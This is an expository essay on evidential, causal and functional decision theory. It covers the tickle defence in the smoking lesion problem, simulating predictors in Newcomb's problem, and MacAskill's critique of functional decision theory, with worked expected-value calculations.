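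Ellery Eells generalised the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). People do not always feel anything as distinct as a craving, but he argued that a sophisticated chooser can always know what she believes and wants. Philosophers call a proposition describing these attitudes a "metatickle". Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem, where he thought a common cause produces both the choice and the prediction, and concluded that EDT agrees with CDT there too. His version therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to take one box and smoke. Ahmed accepts the defence for the smoking lesion but remains a one-boxer. He holds that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who faces it.

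Neal doubts that the tickle defence explains why nearly everyone would smoke. He suspects that people apply causal reasoning intuitively, and that the defence is a later attempt to reach the same answer without mentioning causes. He agrees with Ahmed that someone who can detect the tickle isn't in a genuine smoking lesion problem, since EDT and CDT then agree about what she should do.

### What the chooser knows about her own desires

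Both premises of the defence are open to question. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, discusses a variant by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which the gene also affects whether people who intend to smoke succeed. Ahmed replies that the woman is then choosing only whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene even if succeeding is, so EDT still recommends trying. The post accepts this reply.

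It is more critical of the premise that the chooser knows her own desires. EDT requires her to choose the act with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires, but she could do this without being able to report them. Deliberating may not reveal them in time, either. While she is still undecided, smoking would be bad news, and by the time she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind.

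The post describes a case in which this matters. Everyone with the gene wants to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and all of them smoke. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. You lack the gene, but you don't know this or how strong your desire is. If you refrain, you can be confident that you lack the gene, so EDT recommends refraining, even though the gene influences the choice only through desire. The post expresses some doubt about whether the case is fully coherent. If it is, EDT's recommendation depends on both whether the gene works through desire and whether the chooser can tell what she desires.

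In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) tries to explain where this self-knowledge comes from. He finds it unclear whether Eells meant the attitudes a chooser starts with or those she reaches by deliberating. In Huttegger's model, she repeatedly revises how likely she thinks she is to choose each act, taking into account what this suggests about the world. As she does so, her act gradually stops being evidence. EDT then agrees with CDT in more cases than philosophers had thought, and he finds conflicts only when a chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

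Khan shows that the agreement has further limits. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation of this kind always ends in two-boxing, no matter how the self-knowledge develops. In Death in Damascus, where a traveller tries to avoid Death and Death has predicted which city she will be in, the result can depend on how it develops.

### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Neal describes a version of the smoking problem in which knowing one's desires does not help. Everyone wants to smoke, though much less than they want to avoid cancer, and everyone has the same beliefs. They all once believed, mistakenly, that smoking and cancer were correlated but that neither caused the other. Some people smoked anyway and others did not. Later research found that the two had become correlated. A randomized trial found that smoking had no effect on cancer, and interviews found no difference between smokers and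 non-smokers in beliefs or desires.

Neal thinks the only remaining explanation is that people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, while people without it tend to use one that recommends refraining. Both groups consider themselves rational.

A woman in this world learns nothing about whether she has the lesion from her desire to smoke, because everyone has the same desire. If 82 per cent of smokers and 18 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, EDT again values smoking at $187,400 and refraining at $813,600. So the route by which the lesion affects smoking matters under EDT, which recommends smoking if the lesion works through a desire that she notices and refraining if it works through her decision rule. CDT recommends smoking in both cases.

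Eells and Ahmed had considered and rejected this possibility. Ahmed argued that the lesion must also promote smoking among people who don't know that smoking is a sign of anything. EDT and CDT give these people the same advice, so a lesion that merely made people favour one theory over the other could not make them more likely to smoke. Neal accepts this for the problem Ahmed had in mind, but in Neal's version everyone knows about the correlation, so there are no uninformed smokers to explain.

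The blog post reports another argument by Ahmed. If you would refrain only because smoking would be bad news, then you learn from refraining only that you are inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the gene. But if the lesion affects which rule people follow, as in Neal's version, then that inclination is evidence about the lesion.

Eells objected that a rational person's choice of decision rule does not depend on the lesion. Her training, genetic make-up and whatever else makes her rational would overwhelm any influence the lesion had on that choice. The lesion could therefore affect what she believes and wants, but not how she reasons from those beliefs and desires to a decision. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, a later article by Eells and Sober, likewise defends EDT with assumptions about the nature of rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

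Neal replies that this requires everyone involved to have worked out which decision theory is right, not just to be generally sensible and trying to reason well. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people have been wrong about decision theory for decades, whichever side is right. The size of the prizes also supports Neal's case, because it makes even a very slight correlation enough for EDT to recommend refraining. A chooser could therefore ignore the lesion's influence on people's reasoning only if that influence were almost nil.

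The tickle defence could be extended to the decision rule itself, but this works only if the woman can be sure how she will reason before she has finished reasoning. If she already knows that she follows EDT, she has the good news before she acts, and smoking would not take it away. Ahmed's discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives grounds for doubting that she can be sure. He argues that if two prisoners share a chancy mechanism of deliberation, neither can tell from her beliefs, desires or passing inclinations what she will decide. She finds out only by deciding, so her decision remains evidence about the other prisoner's. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this for prisoners but not for smokers.

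Neal thinks the woman should smoke in his version too. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational to us get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and health. We would hardly try to avoid cancer by doing something we considered irrational.

Neal also imagines a test for the lesion, assuming that knowing the result has no value in itself. CDT recommends smoking whatever the result, so a follower of CDT would not pay for the test. EDT also recommends smoking once the result is known, because smoking is then no longer evidence about the lesion. Suppose that paying for the test is as good a sign of not having the lesion as refraining from smoking is, since followers of EDT are the ones with a reason to pay. EDT then assigns a value of $814,600 minus the fee to paying and smoking, and $813,600 to refraining without the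 test. It would therefore recommend paying any fee below $1,000 for a result that has no effect on what the agent does next, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

Ahmed answers a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the chooser faces a different problem after the test than before it, because her act is a symptom only before the test. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think that a symptom is a reason to act.

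### Sjölander's model

Sjölander represents the smoking problem with structural equations, a standard tool in statistics for describing causes. Each variable has an equation, and the variables on the right-hand side cause the one on the left:

lesion := f₁(other factors)

decision theory := f₂(other factors)

model of the world := f₃(decision theory, other factors)

smoking := f₄(decision theory, model of the world, lesion, other factors)

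cancer := f₅(lesion, smoking, other factors)

utility := f₆(smoking, cancer, other factors)

The functions can take any form. Each equation has its own "other factors", which are statistically independent of those in the other equations. A complete set of values for these factors represents one person. To work out what would happen if that person smoked, we delete the equation for smoking and set smoking to "yes" in the other equations. Her lesion status stays the same, because smoking does not appear in the equation for the lesion.

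In these equations, the lesion affects smoking directly but does not affect a person's decision theory. Sjölander points out that someone who follows EDT or CDT acts only on her theory and her model of the world, so the lesion cannot influence whether she smokes. The lesion can therefore affect smoking only if the population includes people who follow neither theory. Neal's version requires only adding the lesion to the equation for decision theory, which Sjölander's framework allows.

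Sjölander defines EDT and CDT in terms of averages over a population. EDT compares the average utility of people who smoke with that of people who don't, while CDT compares what the average would be if everyone smoked with what it would be if nobody did. He proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, under which each person should choose the act that would give *her* the highest utility, according to her own model.

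In his example, smoking can harm some people and not others. Sixty per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent not smoking. Followers of CDT who know these figures all smoke, and 60 per cent of them get the better result. If everyone followed personal decision theory and knew her own case, everyone would get the better result. In the standard problem, where smoking is harmless and pleasant, personal decision theory recommends smoking.

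Sjölander assumes that the model each theory relies on is correct and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses. He proves that if his policy-maker wants the highest average utility, no theory does better than personal decision theory. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone choose the same act, such as EDT.

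The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. For personal decision theory, it means that each person knows exactly what her utility would be under each act. Someone who knew this and chose the better act could not do worse than she would under another theory. As Sjölander notes, such knowledge also removes the difference between evidential and causal reasoning, because she could learn nothing new from her act. The tickle defence requires far less, only that she know what she believes and wants.

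The second assumption holds even when the lesion affects people's decision theories. In the population used above, half the people have the lesion and half get cancer. If a policy-maker persuaded everyone to follow EDT and refrain, half would still get cancer, and the average outcome would be worth $500,000, compared with $501,000 if everyone followed CDT and smoked. In Neal's version, people who already follow EDT are healthier than people who follow CDT, but converting the rest to EDT would not make them healthier.

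## A predictor that simulates the chooser

Unlike a lesion that influences a person's choice, a predictor might model her in such detail that the model is itself a person. Suppose the predictor scans your brain while you sit in a waiting room, simulates your next hour on a very fast computer, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulated person takes one box. Like you, the simulated person remembers your life, sees two boxes and wonders what to do, so you might be the simulated person. If you are, the predictor has not filled the real box yet, and your decision will determine what goes into it.

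Several people thought of this argument independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) reports that he wrote a paper on it twenty years earlier, which *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented it as a new solution to Newcomb's problem in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. In his 2026 paper, Neal finds it strange that philosophers had discussed simulating predictors, such as Lewis's replicas, for so long without noticing the implication.

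The argument depends on self-locating uncertainty, or uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable individuals you are. You could know exactly how the predictor works, and that there is one real chooser and one simulated chooser, without knowing which one you are.

### Why CDT can recommend one box

Assume for now that the simulated person wants the real person to have the money. Neal sets out what the real person receives in each case.

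| | You are real, and the simulated person took one box | You are real, and the simulated person took both | You are simulated, and the real person will take one box | You are simulated, and the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

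Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if you are real, but worse by $1 million if you are simulated. Let s be your credence, or subjective probability, that you are the simulated person. CDT recommends one-boxing when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which simplifies to s > 1/1001, or just under 0.1 per cent. If you have no evidence either way, s is 1/2, and CDT values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing.

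EDT also recommends one-boxing here, and values it $999,000 × R more than two-boxing. When the predictor is nearly perfect, this is nearly twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence about what the other version of you does. At an accuracy of 0.5, your choice provides no such evidence, so the two theories give the same figure.

The argument doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor. Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant errs one time in ten, the simulated person's choice changes the chance of a full box by 80 percentage points, which is worth $800,000. The threshold for s rises only to 1/801.

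Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would always advise you to take both. Neal replies that if you are being simulated, the friend may not be there, and that if the friend is there and understands the situation, they will advise you to take one box.

### A chooser who doubts that the predictor simulates

Neal's calculation assumes the chooser knows that the predictor runs a simulation, but a real chooser might think this very unlikely. Let m be her credence, before she considers her own position, that the predictor simulates her once. Suppose that otherwise it uses a method that creates nobody like her. How large must m be for CDT to recommend taking only one box?

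The answer depends on a dispute about how to count observers. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal discusses, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

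The second method gives more weight to a hypothesis the more people it puts in your position. A simulating predictor puts two people there and any other predictor puts one, so the weights are 2m and 1 − m. Half of the 2m belongs to the simulated person:

s = m / (1 − m + 2m) = m / (1 + m)

This exceeds 1/1001 when m > 1/1000, or 0.1 per cent.

On the first method, finding yourself in this position does not change your credence that the predictor simulates. You simply divide it between the two people:

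s = m / 2

This exceeds 1/1001 when m > 2/1001, or about 0.2 per cent.

Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In one of them, someone offers Beauty a bet each time she wakes. She wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents, so she refuses. But accepting every time would bring her $4 after tails and cost her $3 after heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment.

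The same thing happens with the boxes if m is 0.15 per cent. If everyone in the chooser's position takes one box, the real person gives up $1,000 for a 0.15 per cent chance of an extra million, a chance worth $1,500. Yet a follower of CDT who uses the first method takes both boxes. This favours the lower threshold, which is also the threshold for the hidden trapdoor. But both thresholds are so low that the choice between them will seldom matter.

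These thresholds assume one real person for each simulation. Suppose the predictor runs a single simulation and uses it to fill boxes for 10,000 identical copies of you. Your credence that you are the simulated person is 1/10,001, far below 1/1001, but if you are, your choice determines what goes in all 10,000 boxes. If you care about all the copies, the larger total prize exactly compensates for the smaller probability, and CDT still recommends taking one box.

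### Whether the simulation has experiences

You can be unsure whether you are the simulated person only if a simulated person would have experiences like yours. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, a simulation might behave exactly like you without being conscious. You could then infer from your own experience that you are real. Neal thinks you should treat such a predictor like one that relies on statistics, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes.

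What the predictor is made of can therefore change what CDT recommends, even if the steps it goes through and its accuracy stay the same. Lewis's replicas include an atom-for-atom copy of the chooser and a pattern of bits in a computer. Suppose the chooser is certain that only living tissue can be conscious. If the predictor uses the atom-for-atom copy, she might be the replica, and CDT recommends taking one box. If it uses the pattern of bits, she knows she is not the replica, and CDT recommends taking both.

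Only a chooser with very firm views about consciousness is in this position. Let f be her credence that the simulation would be conscious. If she knows that the predictor simulates, f takes the place of m in the calculations above, so she should take one box unless f is below about 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. If she is unsure of both points, she should instead use the probability that the predictor simulates and the simulation is conscious. Someone who gives each a probability of 10 per cent, and treats them as independent, gets 1 per cent, which is well above that threshold. Consciousness is so poorly understood that few people are entitled to be as confident as two-boxing requires.

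Someone who reasons "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation, so I will take both boxes" faces a further difficulty. A faithful simulation, conscious or not, goes through the same steps and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The real person is right that she is not the simulation, but she still finds nothing in that box. A follower of CDT can accept this outcome, as she does in the ordinary problem.

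A different mechanism avoids the question of machine consciousness. *A real life Newcomb's Paraodox*, a blog post whose author had received a sedative that blocks long-term memories, suggests that such a drug makes the predictor less hypothetical. Suppose an experimenter gives you the drug, offers you the boxes and notes your choice. Once you have forgotten, the experimenter fills the opaque box to match that choice and offers you the boxes again, this time for real money. You know the plan, but you can't tell which round you are in. You are the chooser in both rounds, so the first-round chooser is certainly conscious. CDT recommends one-boxing, for the same reason as before.

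### Predicting a choice without reproducing it

Aaronson argues that an accurate predictor has to reproduce the whole person. He imagines a chooser who thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a hidden candy bar, then counts the letters in these names and takes one box because the total is odd. Since you could base your choice on any memory, he argues, a predictor that never fails must have access to all of them. He calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with a term from the theory of computation, because anyone who could reliably predict this choice could predict everything else about you.

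Readers of the post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the predictor must reproduce everything the choice might depend on, and that this would still create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choosing. One reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

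This last objection is a good one, because Aaronson's argument is about what a chooser *could* base her decision on, while a predictor needs to consider only what she does base it on. A teacher can use a calculator to predict a good student's answer to a multiplication problem without reproducing any of the student's thoughts. Similarly, a predictor could deduce that you would take both boxes if it knew that you followed CDT and that you were certain you were not a simulation. This deduction need not involve anyone who has your experiences. If you knew that the predictor worked this way, you would know that you were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

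One response is to count anything that predicts you equally well as an instance of you, whether it simulates your thoughts or proves a theorem about them. This avoids needing a theory of consciousness, but it changes what "an instance of you" means. Even if the result of a proof depends on how you reason, it doesn't follow that you might be the proof, because the proof may not involve anyone wondering which box to take. The case for one-boxing would then have to rest on that dependence, as it does in FDT, rather than on uncertainty about who you are.

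### Whether the simulated person wants the real person to have the money

A simulated chooser will probably cease to exist soon after choosing, whatever she chooses. Neal considers a chooser who, if simulated, would not care what happened to the real person. She should decide as if she were real, because if she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to anything she cares about. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the ordinary problem.

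Neal finds this attitude bizarre, because the simulated person has almost exactly the real person's thoughts and is never sure that she isn't the real person. He also doubts that it is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about herself, and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

This second argument is not conclusive. An egoist can say that she cares about her future self because that person will develop out of her, and the real chooser will not develop out of the simulated one. But CDT needs very little concern to recommend one box. Let k be the value that the simulated person places on a dollar for the real person, as a fraction of the value that the real person places on a dollar for herself. With even odds of being either one, CDT recommends one-boxing when

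k × 1,000,000 > 1,000

so a simulated person who cares only a five-hundredth as much about the real person's money should still take one box. Neal also gives a case in which the question does not arise, where the chooser had intended all along to give the money to charity. She wants the charity to have it whichever person she is.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reports Joyce's view that the chooser in Newcomb's problem must, by definition, believe that her act does not affect the prediction. Someone who thinks she may be the simulation does not believe this. Neal accepts that the case may also violate one of his own conditions, since the chooser is not sure that the boxes are already full or empty when she decides. He says that if it does, a Newcomb problem with nearly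 perfect prediction is impossible, and if it does not, the right choice in that problem is to take one box, as CDT recommends.

It would be hard to restore the original problem by telling the chooser that she is real, because a simulation can't easily be faithful to a chooser who knows this. A faithful simulation would include the same announcement, so she could not learn from it whether she is real. If only the real chooser heard it, the simulation would differ from her in a way that could easily affect the choice. Some differences might be harmless, such as a small mark on the wall that only the real chooser sees. But if she knew what the mark meant, her reasoning would change, and the simulation would no longer reproduce it.

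Predictors and simulations are not equivalent under CDT. Barnett follows Lewis in treating them as equivalent, and concludes that a decision theory should count dependence on both as relevant or on neither. Barnett's own example is a psychologist who predicts people's choices from facts about their past, such as their childhoods or their responses to inkblot tests. Of the 100 people who chose each option, he predicted 99 correctly. Nobody in his files has experiences you could mistake for your own. If a simulation had the same record, you might be the simulated person, and CDT would give the opposite of its advice in the psychologist's case.

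The argument does not apply to Lewis's two prisoners either, even if they are exact copies and neither knows which one she is. Whichever prisoner you are, taking the thousand makes you richer and costs the other prisoner a million. You would have a causal reason to leave the thousand only if you cared about the other prisoner's money, and you would then have that reason even if you knew which prisoner you were.

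### What a near-perfect record suggests about the mechanism

Neal thinks that an accuracy of about 0.9999 requires a detailed simulation of people's thoughts and of the room they are in, because some choices will depend on events that cannot be predicted statistically, such as whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. If he is right, the predictor's accuracy is evidence of how it works.

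Low or moderate accuracy is not evidence that a predictor simulates the chooser. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) gives two examples. Neuroscientists used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds in advance, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson wrote a crude program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next from patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, without any information about the person's brain.

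It is less clear that near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation. If every participant had published an essay defending one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor could read the essays and hardly ever be wrong. Neal can answer that this is not a Newcomb problem, because the participants, like Cassandra's philosophy student, can work out the prediction before choosing. But a student who had just begun her studies could not work it out, and a predictor might still predict people like her very accurately without simulating anyone.

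We also do not know whether a human being can be simulated accurately. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson regards it as an open scientific question whether this prevents an outsider from copying a brain and predicting its choices, or whether the features that matter are coarse enough to measure. Neal suspects that one could create a conscious being very like the chooser, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original. If the chooser were instead a program on an ordinary digital computer, in an artificial environment, the predictor could copy her exactly and run the copy faster. Neal is unsure whether this would create a second conscious being or just run the same one twice. If there were only one, its single choice would determine both what the predictor puts in the opaque box and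 which boxes are taken, so CDT would clearly recommend one-boxing.

Even a chooser who starts out thinking simulation very unlikely can change her mind quickly. Suppose her credence in simulation is one in 10,000, and she thinks that if the predictor isn't simulating her, it is using statistics and is right 80 per cent of the time. A simulating predictor would be right almost every time, so each correct prediction she sees multiplies the odds in favour of simulation by about 1.25. Her credence passes 0.1 per cent after 11 correct predictions in a row, 0.2 per cent after 14 and one half after 42. If she had started at one in a billion, she would need 62 in a row to pass 0.1 per cent.

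This example allows for only two mechanisms, but a long run of successes is equally good evidence for a hidden trapdoor or for a shortcut as accurate as a simulation. CDT also recommends one-boxing if there is a trapdoor, so only the accurate shortcut supports two-boxing. For CDT to recommend two-boxing, the chooser would have to rule out a trapdoor and think such a shortcut roughly 500 to 1,000 times as likely as a simulation, depending on how she counts observers.

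Although R does not appear in the CDT formula, it can therefore affect what CDT recommends by changing the chooser's beliefs about the mechanism. Neal uses this to argue against EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost perfect. If such accuracy requires simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing too, so its appeal in those cases is no reason to prefer EDT. However, this does not explain why one-boxing appeals to people. Most people who favour it have probably never considered that they might be simulated. They may favour it because of the predictor's accuracy alone, which is also EDT's reason for recommending it.

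### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that cannot measure a brain exactly might run several simulations with small random differences and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations, where the participants can choose at random and the simulations reflect this. Suppose that the real person and all three simulated people each take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulated people take one box is

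q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person can expect to receive

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest, at $1,000,000.08, when the probability p of taking one box is about 0.99983. Randomising at this rate brings eight cents more on average than always taking one box. A participant who takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times occasionally collects the extra $1,000 and very rarely loses the $1,000,000, because losing it requires at least two of the three simulated people to take both boxes.

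The gain is trivial, but the reason for it is not. You now have a 1/4 chance of being real. If you are simulated, your choice makes a difference only when the other two simulated people disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box instead of two is

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

If p is 1, this is −$250. You are then certain that every other version of you takes one box, so your vote cannot change the majority, and CDT recommends that you take both. With a single simulation, CDT recommended one box whatever the other version did. At the best value of p, the gain is zero, so you have no reason to regret either result of randomising. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated people as one person who must always make the same choice.

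The formula again gives a gain of −$250 if p is 0. A follower of CDT who is certain that every other version takes both boxes should therefore do the same, and the real person leaves with only $1,000. Under EDT, a participant can avoid this result by treating her choice of p as evidence of the p that the others choose.

Neal does not analyse accidental errors in the simulations, such as a simulated person being distracted at a crucial point, but the same formula applies if p is the chance that each simulated person takes one box. If each of them does so 90 per cent of the time, the other two disagree 18 per cent of the time, and taking one box is worth $134,750 more than taking both. CDT then recommends taking one box without randomising. This holds whenever each simulated person who would otherwise take one box has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking both by accident. Deliberate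 randomising is useful only when the simulations are more reliable than that.

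## A predictor that computes the same function as the chooser

Whether the predictor's model of the chooser could have experiences like hers matters under CDT but not under FDT. FDT recommends one-boxing whenever the prediction depends closely enough on what the chooser's decision function returns, whether the predictor builds a conscious copy of her or does a short calculation on paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "decision function" to mean the rules that lead from a person's beliefs and goals to an act. They treat it as a mathematical function, like addition, which different people and machines can compute at different times and places.

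### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who represents causes as arrows between variables. Pearl's operator do(Y = y) sets the variable Y to the value y, recalculates everything downstream of Y along the arrows, and leaves the rest alone. A follower of CDT picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

where V is the value of the outcome, E is her expectation, ACT is what her body does and x is what she has observed. A follower of FDT picks the a with the highest value of

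E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is her probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function given the inputs P, G and x.

In a CDT follower's graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from her act to the prediction, so setting the act leaves the contents of the box unchanged. In an FDT follower's graph, arrows run from the output of the function to both her act and the prediction. If she sets the output to "one box", the probability of a full box becomes R, and if she sets it to "two boxes", it becomes 1 − R. With an accuracy of 0.99, the values are

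one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT gives the same two figures, but it would give them for any reliable correlation between the act and the box's contents. FDT gives them only if the chooser's graph has an arrow from the function to the prediction. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done this for the non-causal arrows FDT needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

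The two formulas differ mainly in which variable the chooser sets, so one could see FDT as a method for describing problems rather than a rival to CDT. A letter included in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) takes this view. Its writer thinks that people's decision theories are not wrong, but that people cannot correctly formalise a problem with a very good predictor in it. FDT would then clarify ambiguous games so that standard methods give the right answer. On either view, the right choice depends on whether the prediction is downstream of the function, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't settle.

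### Why the material does not matter

In FDT, the relation between the function and whatever computes it is called subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain it using several implementations of one mathematical function, which they take to give the same result even in counterfactual situations.

Suppose that Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators, which differ in design, both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be almost sure that the other shows 7336 too. The dependence allows for error, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

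We would expect two working calculators to give the same answer even without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if we found two on different sides of the universe, we might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, and we would still expect the calculators to agree.

Two calculators can have correlated colours without any subjunctive dependence between them. Suppose that one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner of the first had bought a green one, the second would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other or on any shared function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively.

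The variable in FDT's formula is the output of a function, and the formula doesn't refer to what computes it. The previous section described a chooser who is certain that only living tissue can be conscious. CDT gives her opposite advice about an atom-for-atom replica and a pattern of bits. FDT recommends one-boxing with both, and also with a predictor who reasons about her function on paper. What the predictor is made of affects FDT's advice only if it changes how often the prediction matches the function's output.

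### Why the procedure does matter

FDT is much more sensitive to how the predictor works. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor need not run the chooser's algorithm or anything like it. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she might check only the chooser's nationality. She might instead know how the chooser has acted before, or she might have painted the transparent box in the chooser's favourite colour, green, knowing that the chooser will struggle to leave it behind.

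Suppose the nationality predictor correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. Nationality does not depend on the chooser's decision function, so the probability of a full box is q whichever option the function outputs. Under FDT, one-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so FDT recommends two-boxing. If a predictor with the same record models her function instead, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000. FDT recommends smoking in the lesion problem because the lesion, like nationality, does not depend on her function.

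MacAskill regards this as a serious problem. Most ways of predicting a choice do not involve the chooser's algorithm, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT, and he doubts that this appeal ever depended on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

Most of FDT's defenders in the comments on the essay accept the recommendation and deny that it is a problem. One observes that if the predictor fills the box for every Scot and no English person, an English chooser cannot get the million and may as well take the $1,000. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who also commented on a draft, separates "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to one-box in a purely evidential problem.

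This reply is convincing about nationality for the same reason as with hair colour. But MacAskill is right that FDT doesn't support people who favour one-boxing because of the success rate alone.

His second example is harder to classify. A predictor who goes by past behaviour may have no model of the chooser. But if the chooser faced the same problem before, with the same beliefs and evidence, her recorded choice is an output of her decision function. FDT would recommend one-boxing, even though the predictor computed nothing. If the record is instead about whether she returns extra change in shops, FDT's recommendation is much less clear.

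### A predictor that usually goes by nationality

Now suppose that the predictor computes the chooser's function with probability p, and otherwise goes by nationality. Let q again be the probability that the nationality method fills the box. FDT assigns these values:

one-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with q cancel, and one-boxing is better when p × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or p > 0.001. This is also how likely a hidden trapdoor must be before CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor computes the function correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the output changes the chance of a full box by 80 percentage points and the threshold rises to 0.00125.

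FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes when p is 0.0009 and one box when p is 0.0011. The recommended option's expected payoff is only $100 higher in each case, so the switch is less arbitrary than it may look.

MacAskill describes a more troubling switch. He imagines a physical state S, like the lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also, by some blind process, puts money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. Next he supposes that S affects the box through another agent, who examines S, sees that the chooser will one-box and puts the money in. He presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. But the agent might understand what she is doing fully, partly or not at all, and FDT's recommendation must change somewhere along this range. In another series of cases, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor.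 MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could reverse the rational choice.

A commenter who worked at MIRI disputes the first series. The commenter argues that if S is a fact about the chooser that comes before her decision, like a lesion, then S does not depend on her function, and it makes no difference whether an agent reads S. FDT would then recommend two-boxing throughout the series.

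The usual reply to both series is that every theory on which we should choose the best option sometimes switches its recommendation abruptly. A traveller who cares only about price will change hotels once the first becomes even slightly more expensive than the second. Demski makes the same point about CDT, whose recommendation can switch when a coin that decides between two causal structures becomes slightly more biased.

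This reply works for the predictor who sometimes goes by nationality, but it does not fully answer MacAskill. Because hotel prices rise gradually, the traveller is almost indifferent when she switches. In MacAskill's second series, however, the chooser could know exactly how S works at every step. If S either depends on her function or does not, then the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to nearly $1 million at a single step.

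FDT's defenders can avoid the leap if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the chooser's output changes the probability of a full box. If d rises smoothly from 0 as S becomes more like a predictor, FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. But this requires a way to determine d for a process that only partly resembles the chooser.

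### Near-copies and partial resemblance

Demski gives an example of weak dependence in which a Scottish chooser two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10 per cent of Scots heard as children. If she had one-boxed, those 10 per cent might well have one-boxed too, but Demski adds that this might not be enough to change the prediction.

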